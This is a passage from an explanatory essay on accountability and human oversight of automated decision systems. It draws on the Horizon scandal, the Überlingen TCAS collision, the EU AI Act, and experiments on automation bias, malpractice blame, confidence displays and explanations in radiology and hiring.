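Meanwhile, some members of the House of Lords tried to abolish the presumption. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that Baroness Chakrabarti proposed admitting computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was satisfied it was reliable. She withdrew the proposal in March 2026. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the sub-postmasters, said he had the impression that the minister preferred to act through the rules of criminal procedure. He also read from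 the minister's letter about other countries, such as France, where digital evidence must be shown to be reliable and unaltered.

The committee that writes those rules had an item on computer evidence on its *1 May 2026 agenda*. But *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect on 5 October, did not change the part on hearsay, where that item belonged, so the presumption appears to stand.

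Procedural rules may help, but they would have to address a problem Baroness Kidron raised in the same debate. She asked how someone can contest a computer's output without proper access to the system that produced it. Lord Beamish added that the Post Office was opposing the first appeal over Capture, the accounting program it used before Horizon.

### Whether a machine leaves nobody to answer

Nobody prosecuted the Horizon software, which fits the second premise. A program can display reasons for its output, but it cannot have a duty to explain that output, and it cannot care about a penalty. Some philosophers think this can leave nobody who can fairly be made to answer for what a machine does.

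In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) argues that people normally answer for a machine because they can predict and control it. If a machine keeps learning while in use, its maker and its operator may both be unable to predict what it will do. Holding either responsible would then be unfair, and the machine cannot be responsible instead.

In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) applies similar reasoning to weapons. Suppose an autonomous weapon bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned that it could select unexpected targets, and the officer who sent it out did not choose this one. Punishing the weapon would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thinks a war can be fought justly only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

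One reply is that people can answer for choosing to use something unpredictable. A tiger's owner cannot predict whom it will bite, which is a good reason to hold him responsible if he leaves the cage open. Similarly, an officer who deploys a weapon knowing it may attack the wrong people answers for taking that risk. The developer answers for how it tested the weapon and what it told the officer.

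The law can also require someone to pay compensation without finding anyone at fault. The EU's new product liability rules treat software as a product, so its makers can owe compensation for harm caused by defects even if they weren't careless. The rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

These replies close most, but not all, of the gap. If everyone takes reasonable care and a machine still kills someone, a company can pay compensation, but nobody deserves blame. The same can happen with a medicine or a bridge. Machines that learn may make such cases more common, which is a reason to use them cautiously when lives are at stake.

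The second premise still holds, because people always end up answering for the outcome. But the first now holds only in part. If the manufacturer of an AI reader had to answer for every tumour the software missed, the radiologist would answer for less, perhaps only for using it on the right patients and reporting its faults. The manufacturer would then have most of the reason to keep the means of judging the software.

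### Trust and mere reliance

Because a machine cannot answer for anything, some philosophers go further and deny that anyone can trust one. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) distinguishes trusting someone from merely relying on them. When people we trust fail us, they let us down or even betray us. Immanuel Kant took his daily walk so punctually that his neighbours could tell the time by it. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he had never agreed to keep time for them.

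Mark Ryan (2020) applies the distinction to AI in *In AI We Trust*. Some accounts of trust require the trusted person to have a certain motive, such as goodwill towards us, while others require that we can hold her to a commitment. Ryan argues that AI meets neither requirement, because it has no such motives and cannot be held responsible. AI can be trusted on a third account, where trusting something means predicting that it will perform well, but Ryan considers this reliance rather than trust. He also worries that calling AI trustworthy draws attention away from the people who should answer for it.

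If Ryan is right, people cannot trust machines at all, let alone fully. But the radiologist would still have to decide when to act on the tag without checking it, and what evidence would justify doing so. Lee and See wrote their definition for decisions like hers, so it allows trust in machines.

Ordinary usage doesn't clearly support Ryan either. Nguyen, who describes trust as an unquestioning attitude, thinks a climber can trust her rope and that people can feel betrayed by objects they have built their lives around. A defender of Baier could reply that a climber who feels betrayed by a rope is confused, or is really angry with whoever made it.

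A company that sells an AI reader makes claims about how accurate it is and for which patients, and customers can hold the company to those claims. Apparent trust in the machine may therefore be partly trust in its maker, in Baier's full sense. This gives an operator reason to find out what the maker has promised, because outside those promises she is relying on a machine that nobody has agreed to answer for.

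### When a rule tells pilots whom to follow

The third premise is that people who answer for a decision have reason to keep the means of judging it. In one part of aviation, an operator who acts on her own judgement can make a disaster more likely.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were on a collision course near Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller in Zurich was covering two workstations alone and noticed the conflict late. He told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, their plane's automatic collision-avoidance system, TCAS, told them to climb, while the cargo plane's TCAS told its crew to descend. The cargo crew followed the system and the Russian crew followed the controller. Both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

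The two TCAS units had exchanged signals so that one would tell its crew to climb and the other would tell its crew to descend. The controller could not see these commands. Without them, a pilot has no good way to tell which instruction is right, and a pilot who chooses for himself may undo the other pilot's avoiding maneuver.

German investigators found that the international rules on such conflicts had been incomplete and partly contradictory. The rules now clearly require pilots to follow TCAS even if the controller tells them to do the opposite, unless following TCAS would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot leaves an assigned course to follow TCAS, the controller is not responsible for keeping that aircraft apart from the others affected until the conflict is over.

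The rule establishes in advance who is responsible for what. It also ensures that operators rely on the system even if they don't personally trust it. A pilot who doubts TCAS climbs when it signals a climb, just as an enthusiastic colleague would, and if anyone later asks why she disobeyed the controller, she can cite the rule.

The third premise therefore doesn't hold for every operator and every decision. It is more plausible as a claim about the whole arrangement, because somebody still has to judge whether the rule prevents more collisions than it causes. Regulators and accident investigators make that judgement with flight recordings and time that the pilot doesn't have. Even the pilot doesn't trust the system fully, because the rule applies to one kind of emergency and lets her refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger the aircraft.

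Few other decisions suit such a rule so well. TCAS has one narrow task, pilots have seconds to act, and its coordinated instructions work only if both crews obey them. If a hospital ordered its radiologists always to follow an AI reader, they could no longer correct its errors, and the hospital would gain no coordination in return.

A rule also cannot control whom people blame. In 2004, a man whose wife and two children had died at Überlingen killed the controller. The controller's employer had tolerated having only one person working at night, and maintenance had disabled the telephone lines and part of the warning software. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four other employees of the company over the deaths at Überlingen.

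### Laws that require human oversight

The EU's AI Act tries to give the people who oversee AI the means to judge it. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Providers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The design must also enable that person to stay aware of automation bias. For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

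Article 14 puts these duties on the provider, and another article requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. The Act therefore requires others to give the operator what she would need to answer for each outcome, though it doesn't itself make her answer for it.

These duties are not yet in force. Most were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

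The EDPS doubts that putting a person in charge achieves much by itself. Its paper uses four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues (2024): the operator needs a way to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to overrule the system, and intentions that suit the role. Laws and organisations often assume that these conditions hold when they do not.

In Poland, for example, job centres used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different amounts of help. Advisers were formally allowed to change the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above, so an adviser who changed a result could get into trouble.

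The EDPS also warns that organisations may use oversight to excuse a poor system, and may test the system less because they expect people to catch its errors. It advises organisations to treat a system as if it made the decisions itself when operators rely heavily on its recommendations. The EU's highest court reasoned similarly in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can count as an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it, even though a lender makes the final choice.

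The paper's examples are mostly well-known failures, so they don't show how often oversight works. The German radiologists, who had time, training and the authority to disagree, did catch some of their software's mistakes.

The condition about intentions poses the biggest problem for the argument from accountability, because whether it is met depends on whom the operator answers to. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices where they differed. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but managers held them accountable for meeting targets for how many went out, and many employees passed notices without a proper check.

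The EDPS describes a similar result from an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias and others from an AI that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Answering to an employer gave them a reason to judge whether a recommendation suited the employer, which is different from judging whether it was fair to the applicant.

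## What being held accountable does to checking

An operator who expects to explain her decisions has a reason to check the system more carefully. But she also has a reason to prefer decisions that are easy to defend, and agreeing with the system is often easiest to defend. Researchers first studied both effects by telling operators they would have to answer for their work. More recently, researchers have asked mock jurors and members of the public whom they would blame for an error.

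### Students who answered for different things

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) gave students simulated flights and an imperfect automated aid, as in Skitka's NASA study. This time the researchers told one group that it would have to account for its overall performance, another for the accuracy of its responses, a third for the speed of its responses, and a fourth for keeping a symbol on a moving target. A fifth group did not have to account for anything.

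Students held accountable for their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors. Being accountable for speed or for the target task did not reduce either kind. All four groups expected to be judged, so that expectation alone can't explain the improvement. The students seem to have put their effort into whatever they had to answer for, which included noticing when the aid was wrong only in the first two groups.

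Holding people strictly accountable can lead them to check less. If a hospital judges a radiologist only by how many scans she reads each day, taking a second look at a scan lowers her count.

In these early experiments the researcher was present as an authority figure, and people comply more readily when one is nearby. In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) had 40 people play a computer simulation alongside an automated agent with no authority figure present. Wilkins told half to expect an interview afterwards and the other half that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how much they shared with the agent and in both players' scores, so expecting an interview seems to have changed behaviour even without an authority figure in the room. But the task involved cooperating with the agent rather than catching its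 errors.

Wilkins found only two earlier studies of accountability in work with automation and points out that nobody knows how long the effect lasts. Experiments usually end within hours, so they don't show whether the effect would persist for a radiologist who may sign reports for 30 years.

### Pilots who felt accountable

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, describe two experiments, one with students and one with commercial pilots, in which participants flew simulated flights with automated aids. In both, people who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check that it was working correctly, and they made fewer errors.

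The experiment with pilots is weaker evidence than it seems. The fuller account, published in 1998, reports that making some pilots accountable and others not had no significant effect on their performance. The link appeared only when the researchers regrouped the pilots by how accountable they said they had felt.

Regrouping people in this way can produce a link between feeling accountable and checking even if accountability has no effect. Suppose 10 of 20 pilots are careful by temperament and check the automation 80% of the time, while the other 10 check it 40% of the time. Eight of the careful pilots say they feel accountable, and so do two of the others. The pilots who feel accountable then check 72% of the time on average and the rest 48%, although the feeling hasn't changed what anyone does. Checking could also affect whether pilots report feeling accountable, because a pilot who has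 just double-checked everything may conclude that he must have felt accountable.

Accountability may still matter to pilots. They already answer for their passengers' lives and can lose their licences. The accountability imposed by the experimenter may have failed because it added little to what they already felt. We can't tell from the experiment whether this explanation or one of the others is right.

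It also found that when pilots described their decisions afterwards, they tended to "remember" signs they would have expected but that had not been there. So an airline that asks a pilot why he shut down an engine may hear a sincere account of a warning light that never came on. If it judges him by that account alone, it will think he checked more than he did.

### A warning about errors did more than a reminder of responsibility

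In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) gave 52 students a simulated combat task in which they identified targets with an automated aid. The aid was right 60% of the time for some students and 80% for others. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students whom the researchers held accountable.

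Shah and Bliss suggest that accountability can reduce the harm an unreliable aid does. The result fits that reading, because if students check every target themselves, their errors should depend less on the aid's quality. But the result would also fit if students had started ignoring the aid, which may be wise when it is right 60% of the time but could waste useful advice when it is right 80% of the time. There were also only about 13 students for each of the four combinations of aid and accountability.

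A later experiment on hiring found no benefit from telling people that they were responsible. People who share a task with a machine may feel less responsible for the result, a danger that Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, raises for military systems in particular. If so, reminding them of their responsibility should make them check more. The experiment, which Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) report in *Check the box!*, tested this by having 93 people, mostly psychology students, play HR professionals.

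Participants chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using a dashboard that rated each applicant. The researchers had planted three errors per job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated a third because it did not recognise that applicant's academic title. Participants could find the errors only by opening the applicants' profiles, and the software recorded how long they spent there and how many pages they visited.

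*Check the box!* compared three groups of participants using a dashboard. The control group learned only how the dashboard worked. The second group also read that similar systems had made errors, so checking was essential. The third group read instructions that cited the EU's data-protection law and said that participants were responsible for the decision, had to verify the dashboard's ratings, and would be asked about their reasoning afterwards.

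The group that read about errors checked more than the control group, but the group that read about its own responsibility did not. Across all participants, those who checked more tended to choose better applicants.

The checking rule suggests a reason. Responsibility increases the operator's loss from an error, while a warning increases how likely she thinks an error is. Suppose she believes the system is wrong once in 10,000 cases. With the earlier figures, a check is worth 0.6 to her. If responsibility triples her stake, the check is worth 1.8, still far below the 30 needed to justify it. With her original stake, a warning that convinces her the error rate is 1% makes the check worth 60.

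This explanation is only a possibility, because the experiment did not measure what error rate people had in mind. With about 30 people in each group, Kupfer and colleagues could also have missed a small effect of responsibility. A paragraph about data-protection law probably puts less pressure on a student than an interviewer waiting in the next room.

### Answering for the process or for the outcome

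A hospital can hold a radiologist accountable for whether her report was right (*outcome accountability*) or for how she arrived at it (*process accountability*). She fails only the outcome standard if she reads a wrongly tagged examination carefully and still passes it, and only the process standard if she passes a correctly tagged one without looking.

In a 1999 review of research on accountability, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people are more likely to think carefully and self-critically when they are held accountable for how they decide. Someone judged only on the result can't do much about luck, and may become anxious or cling to a decision already made.

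*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), a later paper that Tetlock co-wrote, qualifies this. The researchers had more than a thousand people make forecasts over ten months and randomly assigned them to answer for their process, their outcomes, both or neither. All the accountable groups did better than the unaccountable one, but those who answered for outcomes were more accurate than those who answered for process, and the gap grew over time.

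Forecasters in a tournament receive many results, so their scores soon show who is good. An operator who works with a reliable system sees few errors, so her record shows much less about how well she checks. Suppose a radiologist passes 200 examinations without rereading any, and the system that tagged them gets 0.3% of tags wrong. There is a 55% chance that she has let no errors through. A colleague who rereads all 200 and catches 60% of the wrong tags has a 79% chance. Each will probably have a clean record. But in every case, whether or not the tag was wrong, a radiologist either reread the images or didn't.

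Process accountability is therefore probably better than outcome accountability at getting people to check for rare errors, though none of these experiments compared the two for operators of automated systems. The students did improve when they were held accountable for their accuracy, which is an outcome, but the aid makes mistakes often in flights of this kind, so anyone who stops checking soon gets a worse score.

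The weakness of process accountability is that people can complete the required steps without paying attention. A hospital can record that a radiologist opened an image and kept it on the screen for 20 seconds, but not that she was thinking about it. Holding people accountable for outcomes too may partly address this, since people in the forecasting experiment who answered for both process and outcome were more accurate than those who answered for process alone. A hospital could do something similar by planting errors, which would give radiologists frequent results to answer for.

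In that experiment, forecasters who were accountable for their process also shared their knowledge more effectively, and people who observed them became more accurate too. Similarly, a radiologist who has to explain why she overrules an AI reader on images with implants tells her colleagues where the AI is weak, which they would not learn from her error rate.

### What mock jurors hold against a radiologist

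Many doctors worry most about being held accountable in a lawsuit, where the people judging their conduct already know that the patient was harmed. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a 2026 *Nature Health* study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, asked 282 people to judge a hypothetical case. A 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with stroke symptoms. An AI correctly flags the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleeding. Doctors then give the patient a blood thinner, and the missed bleed leads to irreversible brain damage.

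In one version, the radiologist reads the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist reads it first without the AI and then again with it. The radiologist reaches the same conclusion and the patient suffers the same harm in both. Participants who sided with the patient thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. 106 of 142 (74.7%) did so when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist read it twice.

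An earlier experiment suggests how much of that blame comes from disagreeing with the AI. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) presented more than 1,300 people with cases in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed and a lung cancer. For the bleed, 72.9% sided with the patient if the AI had caught it and 50.0% if the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 65.2%. People were not significantly more likely to side with the patient when the AI had also missed the problem than when the radiologist had no AI.

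Some extra blame is reasonable, because a flag gives a radiologist a reason to look again. The strength of that reason depends on how often the flags are right. Few of the alerts in the German screening programme led to a cancer diagnosis, but a juror hears about a single alert that turned out to be right. Information about error rates does affect jurors. When the 2025 participants learned how often the AI's all-clears were wrong, the share siding with the patient in the bleed case fell to 34.0%, though they were judging a radiologist who had agreed with the AI.

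The prospect of such a lawsuit gives the radiologist a reason to accept flags she believes are false. But accepting one can harm the patient, because someone whose stroke comes from a clot may need the drug. Suppose giving the drug to a patient with a bleed does ten times as much harm as withholding it from a patient without one. Then overruling the flag is better for the patient whenever she puts the chance of a bleed below one in 11, or about 9%.

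Now suppose she thinks only about lawsuits, and that damages are proportional to the harm. Jurors fault her for 75% of the flagged bleeds she misses, but for only 10% of the false flags she accepts. (The 10% is a guess, since neither experiment included a radiologist who accepted a false flag.) She will overrule a flag only if she thinks the chance of a bleed is below 1.3%. If she thinks it is between 1.3% and 9%, she protects herself by withholding a drug that the patient should probably have.

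Reading the scan first without the AI reduces the 75% to 53%, which raises her threshold only to 1.9%. Disagreeing with the AI becomes less risky for her, but in this example most of the pressure to agree comes from how rarely anyone blames her for accepting a false flag.

The first reading also takes time, and she has to do it for every scan because she can't know which one will end in court. Suppose it adds a minute per scan, and one scan in 20,000 leads to a lawsuit like this. That is 333 hours of extra reading to reduce the chance of losing one lawsuit by 22 percentage points, or about 1,500 hours for each loss avoided. That much extra reading would be hard to justify for legal protection alone, unless it also helped patients.

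The jurors' judgments can't show whether being held accountable makes a radiologist check more carefully. The jurors learned that the radiologist had read the scan twice, but not how carefully, so a recorded ten-second glance might protect her just as well as a real reading. Recording her first opinion could even make her less willing to change it, because people tend to defend opinions they have committed themselves to. The participants also judged a short written case alone, without hearing lawyers or talking to other jurors, and they did not consider a case in which the radiologist read the scan twice and the AI also missed the bleed.

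### Whom the public blames when a hospital uses AI

Hospitals are held accountable for errors too, and their interests affect how they want radiologists to work. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, ran two experiments in which people read about a patient harmed by medical care. The 299 participants in the first experiment held the hospital most responsible when an AI had acted alone, less when a doctor had worked with an AI, and least when a doctor had acted alone.

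The second experiment, with 602 participants, compared three ways of dividing the work between doctor and AI. In the *autonomous* version, the AI did the main task and the doctor had a limited supervisory role. In the *sequential* version, the AI produced a result, which the doctor then reviewed or built on. In the *interactive* version, the doctor made an independent assessment that drew on the AI's input. Higher ratings mean more responsibility, or a greater likelihood of complaining or taking legal action.

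| Who did the work | Hospital's responsibility | Complaint | Legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| AI with limited oversight (autonomous) | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
| AI, then a doctor's review (sequential) | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
| Doctor using AI input (interactive) | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| Doctor alone | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

Having a doctor supervise or review the AI did not significantly reduce any of the three ratings compared with using the AI alone. Having the doctor make her own assessment reduced the first two to about the level of a doctor working without AI. For the third, legal action, the difference from AI alone could have been due to chance (p = 0.068).

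A hospital that only has a human sign off on an AI's decisions may therefore gain little in the public's eyes, which is a reason to give doctors a real part in the decisions. However, the participants reacted to a description of how the doctor worked. Choi and colleagues suggest that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process, but a hospital could do that without changing how its doctors work.

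The results also give hospitals a reason to avoid AI that would help patients. If an AI reader halved the number of missed tumours, each one it still missed might make people angrier, and those are the cases that reach the newspapers. The ratings can't show whether a hospital would face more complaints in total, because they measure the reaction to one error, not the number of errors.

### When accountability leads to checking, cover or needless override

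How an operator responds to being held accountable depends largely on when she learns that she will be, and on what she knows about the people she answers to. Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability did most good when people knew about it before they decided and did not know what their audience thought. People who already know which answer the audience prefers can give it without thinking the question through, and those who learn that they are accountable only after deciding tend to look for arguments in favour of what they have done.

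Operators often know what their audience prefers. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla study managers who receive advice from an algorithm or a person. They point out that accountability can make decisions worse when managers anticipate a third party's preferences and, for example, choose the advice they expect that party to value. An operator who does this may examine the system's output very carefully, but she is checking whether she can defend it.

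Hospitals can create such a preference unintentionally. If a radiologist has to spend five minutes writing a justification each time she overrules an AI reader, but doesn't have to justify agreeing with it, she will overrule it less often, including when it is wrong. The hospital's records will then make it look as if she and the AI nearly always reach the same conclusion.

The opposite rule would cause needless overrides. Suppose a manager suspects anyone who always agrees with the system of not checking, so an operator makes sure to overrule it in 10 of every 1,000 cases. The system is wrong in 3 of every 1,000. If her overrides include 60% of those errors, she corrects 1.8 on average and turns 8.2 correct answers into wrong ones. About nine decisions are now wrong instead of three.

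An operator has less reason to favour agreeing or disagreeing with the system if she may have to explain either choice. A hospital, for example, could pick cases of both kinds at random and have a reviewer ask the radiologist about them before anyone knows the outcome, so that the reviewer doesn't judge her with hindsight. The radiologist would also need to know in advance that the reviewer will ask what she saw in the image, and the reviewer should look at the image before seeing her answer or the AI's.

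## Which aids improve calibration and which only raise trust

Asking a radiologist to explain a sample of her decisions may make her look more carefully, but it gives her no information about which of the AI's answers to doubt. Designers have tried to provide it through on-screen figures, explanations and training. Many of these measures change how much operators trust a system without helping them tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

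A measure improves calibration only if operators accept more right advice without accepting more wrong advice, or reject more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice. Suppose the operator who accepted 88 of 90 right recommendations and rejected 2 of 10 wrong ones now sees a banner, added by her hospital, saying that the AI makes mistakes. She then accepts 80 of the right recommendations and rejects 4 of the wrong ones. She catches two more errors but also rejects eight more correct answers, so the banner has made her more suspicious without making her better at telling right advice from wrong.

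The banner could still be worth having if a missed error does more than four times as much harm as a needless override. If she had trusted the system too much, the banner would also bring her overall trust closer to the right level, though she would still not know which cases to check.

Several measures for advice from large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, have had much the same effect as the banner. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared three of them and found that they generally reduced reliance on wrong advice, but also on right advice. Only a disclaimer made people's reliance more appropriate, and only on questions from the American law school admission test. Participants also gained more confidence when they had made the wrong choice about whether to rely on the advice, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether they had chosen well.

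Results elsewhere are just as mixed. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and counted seven in which an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five in which it did harm and six in which it had no clear effect.

### Overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases

The simplest aid is to tell operators how often the system is right. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared this with two more specific kinds of information. In the study, 272 American volunteers recruited online read a few facts about a Californian, such as age, education and working hours, and judged whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. After ten practice cases, they judged 40 more for a bonus and learned after each one whether they had been right.

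One group worked alone. The others received advice from an AI that was right in 32 of the 40 cases. Three of these groups also saw either the AI's overall accuracy, its confidence in that particular answer, or its accuracy on similar people. To get the last figure, the researchers trained a simpler model on the AI's mistakes to sort people into groups for whom the AI did well or badly.

| What participants saw | Average score | Odds of following right advice | Odds of following wrong advice when the case's figure was low | Odds of following wrong advice when the case's figure was high |
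|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Advice only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Advice and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.31 |
| Advice and the AI's confidence | 82.5% | 2.06 | 0.61 | 2.79 |
| Advice and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% | 2.23 | 0.55 | 1.88 |

(The odds are relative to the group that saw only the advice. Someone who follows advice 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1 of following it, and doubling them means following it 89% of the time. The group that saw only the overall accuracy had the same figure for every case, so its last two columns simply cover the same two sets of errors.)

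Telling participants the AI's overall accuracy did not significantly improve their scores. It raised the odds that they followed correct advice by about a third and the odds that they followed wrong advice by about as much, though the second increase could be due to chance. The figure is the same for every case, so it can't help an operator decide which cases to doubt. It can help an operator whose trust is too high or too low overall, but these participants had already watched the AI in the practice round and may have had a sense of its accuracy.

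Participants who saw either of the specific figures did significantly better than those who worked alone. Compared with people who saw only the advice, they followed more of the correct advice and about as much of the wrong advice, so both figures meet the standard. The benefit was modest, however. The best group averaged 33 of the 40 cases right, and anyone who followed the AI every time would have got 32.

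*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), by some of the same researchers, discusses what this means for physicians. It says that accuracy on similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident, but the detailed results do not support this. The researchers had chosen the AI's eight errors so that both the AI's confidence and its accuracy on similar people were misleadingly high for four of them and suitably low for the other four. On the first four, people who saw either figure followed the wrong advice more than people who saw neither. Accuracy on similar people misled them less than the AI's confidence did, but the difference was not statistically significant. The figures helped on the other four errors, where they gave participants a reason to doubt the AI.

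The experimenters chose to split the errors evenly between the two kinds. If most of a real system's errors came with a high figure, either display could make operators worse at rejecting wrong advice. A hospital therefore needs to know how high the figures are when the system is wrong before it shows them to operators.

The advantage of accuracy on similar cases is that it is based on results, which a hospital can compile for its own patients and machines. But the hospital needs enough cases. Behzad and colleagues had data on 196,665 people, whereas a hospital may have followed up only 60 patients with implants, too few to show that the AI rarely errs on them. Someone also has to decide which cases count as similar. If the AI does badly on images from one machine and nobody recorded which machine took each image, nobody can see the problem in the accuracy figures.

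### When a system is wrong about its own confidence

The system computes a confidence score along with its answer, so the score requires no follow-up of patients. A score is well calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that, for example, 90% of the answers scored at 90% are correct. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) cites studies suggesting that showing the score helps people rely on a system appropriately, as long as the score is well calibrated. It adds that many AI models, especially deep learning models, produce poorly calibrated scores.

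A score that is too high can lead an operator to skip checks worth making. Suppose the screen shows 99.9% for a set of images, and the operator follows the checking rule and stops checking them. If the AI is actually right about only 98% of them, each check would have been worth 120 and cost 30, so she loses an average of 90 for every image she leaves unchecked.

A confidence score can also be perfectly calibrated without helping an operator choose which cases to check. If a system is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every case, the score shows only the system's overall accuracy. To help the operator choose, the score has to be lower for the cases the system is more likely to get wrong.

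LLMs can express confidence in words instead of numbers. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with answers from a fictional LLM-based search engine. The study concludes that expressions of uncertainty may reduce over-reliance but the exact wording matters. A page from UC Irvine (2025) describes research by Steyvers and colleagues in which people were less confident in an LLM's answer when its explanation used less confident language. Matching that language to the model's actual confidence helped people judge better when the model was right.

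With written answers, designers also have to decide which parts to mark as uncertain. Ojewale and colleagues titled their 2026 study of visual uncertainty cues, cited by Benk and Sokol, *More is not better*. A large experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) supports that view for at least some kinds of marking. When the system marked uncertainty on individual tokens (the words or parts of words in an LLM's text), people agreed with it more but did not get better at detecting its errors.

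Uncertainty marks on the relations within an answer had a different drawback. People who saw them clicked on fewer links and searched the web less, though they did not agree with the AI more often. The study suggests that people may rely on the AI's stated uncertainty instead of checking the answer independently. This is risky because an LLM can be wrong without being uncertain, and then nothing on the screen prompts people to look further, just as nothing prompts operators when an alarm stays silent.

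### Explanations help when they make checking cheaper

An explanation is meant to let the operator judge the system's reasoning as well as its answer. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, so they raised trust without improving calibration.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task without help. This fits the checking rule. A check worth 18 is not worthwhile at its usual cost of 30, but it is if an explanation points to the exact spot on the image and lowers the cost to 10. If verifying the explanation takes as long as reading the whole image, the operator has no more reason to check than before, and the explanation may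 still persuade her.

In radiology, common explanations often fail this test. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues argue in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) that existing methods, such as maps of the pixels that most influenced the AI, do not let a physician verify the result. A map may show that the AI's result depended mostly on the left lung, but the radiologist still has to examine the lung herself to know whether it contains a tumour.

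*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) measured the effect of an AI's answer separately from the effect of its explanation. The two usually arrive together, so it is easy to credit the explanation with improvements that come from the answer. Participants solved puzzles by working out the missing panel in a pattern. They answered first on their own, again after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation, which was either a heat map or a written rationale. Their accuracy improved when they saw the answer and then levelled off, while their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation.

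Similarly, in research that UC Irvine describes, people were more confident in answers with longer explanations, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

Explanations don't always raise confidence, though. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), experts in nurse scheduling rated their confidence in their decisions at 5.69 out of 7 with only the AI's advice and 5.75 with explanations as well. With 16 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference. Among those without explanations, the more confident experts accepted fewer of the AI's recommendations, which fits the role of self-confidence in Lee's simulated plant.

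### Telling people about a system's limits

A developer can also explain where a system is weak. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 British adults 15 images of skin lesions. Each image came with an AI's melanoma score, a reliability score for that prediction, and a map of the pixels that influenced the prediction. Participants rated how much they trusted each prediction and how accurate they thought it was.

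Before starting, one group learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's prediction, even though the lesion was the same. Three other groups saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones, or one of each, and a fifth group saw no examples. Only the disclosure about altered images reliably affected how well people's ratings matched the AI's performance, and the effect was small. It appeared in ratings of single predictions but not in overall trust in the system, and it depended on which measure of performance the researchers used.

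The ratings did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases either, which is unsurprising because the researchers never told participants which predictions were correct. Participants in the income study learned the answers, so they could find out how often predictions with a high or low figure were right. The skin study shows that using a system without feedback is not enough to calibrate trust, but it did not test whether people learn when they get feedback.

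Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction they had read beforehand. Which of the five sets of cases a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well ratings of single predictions matched the AI's performance, compared with about 3% for the introduction. But the AI performed better on some sets than on others, so the match would have varied between sets even if everyone had rated every prediction at 70%. The set of cases and the introduction mattered about equally for the trust ratings themselves, explaining about 6% and 5% of the variation.

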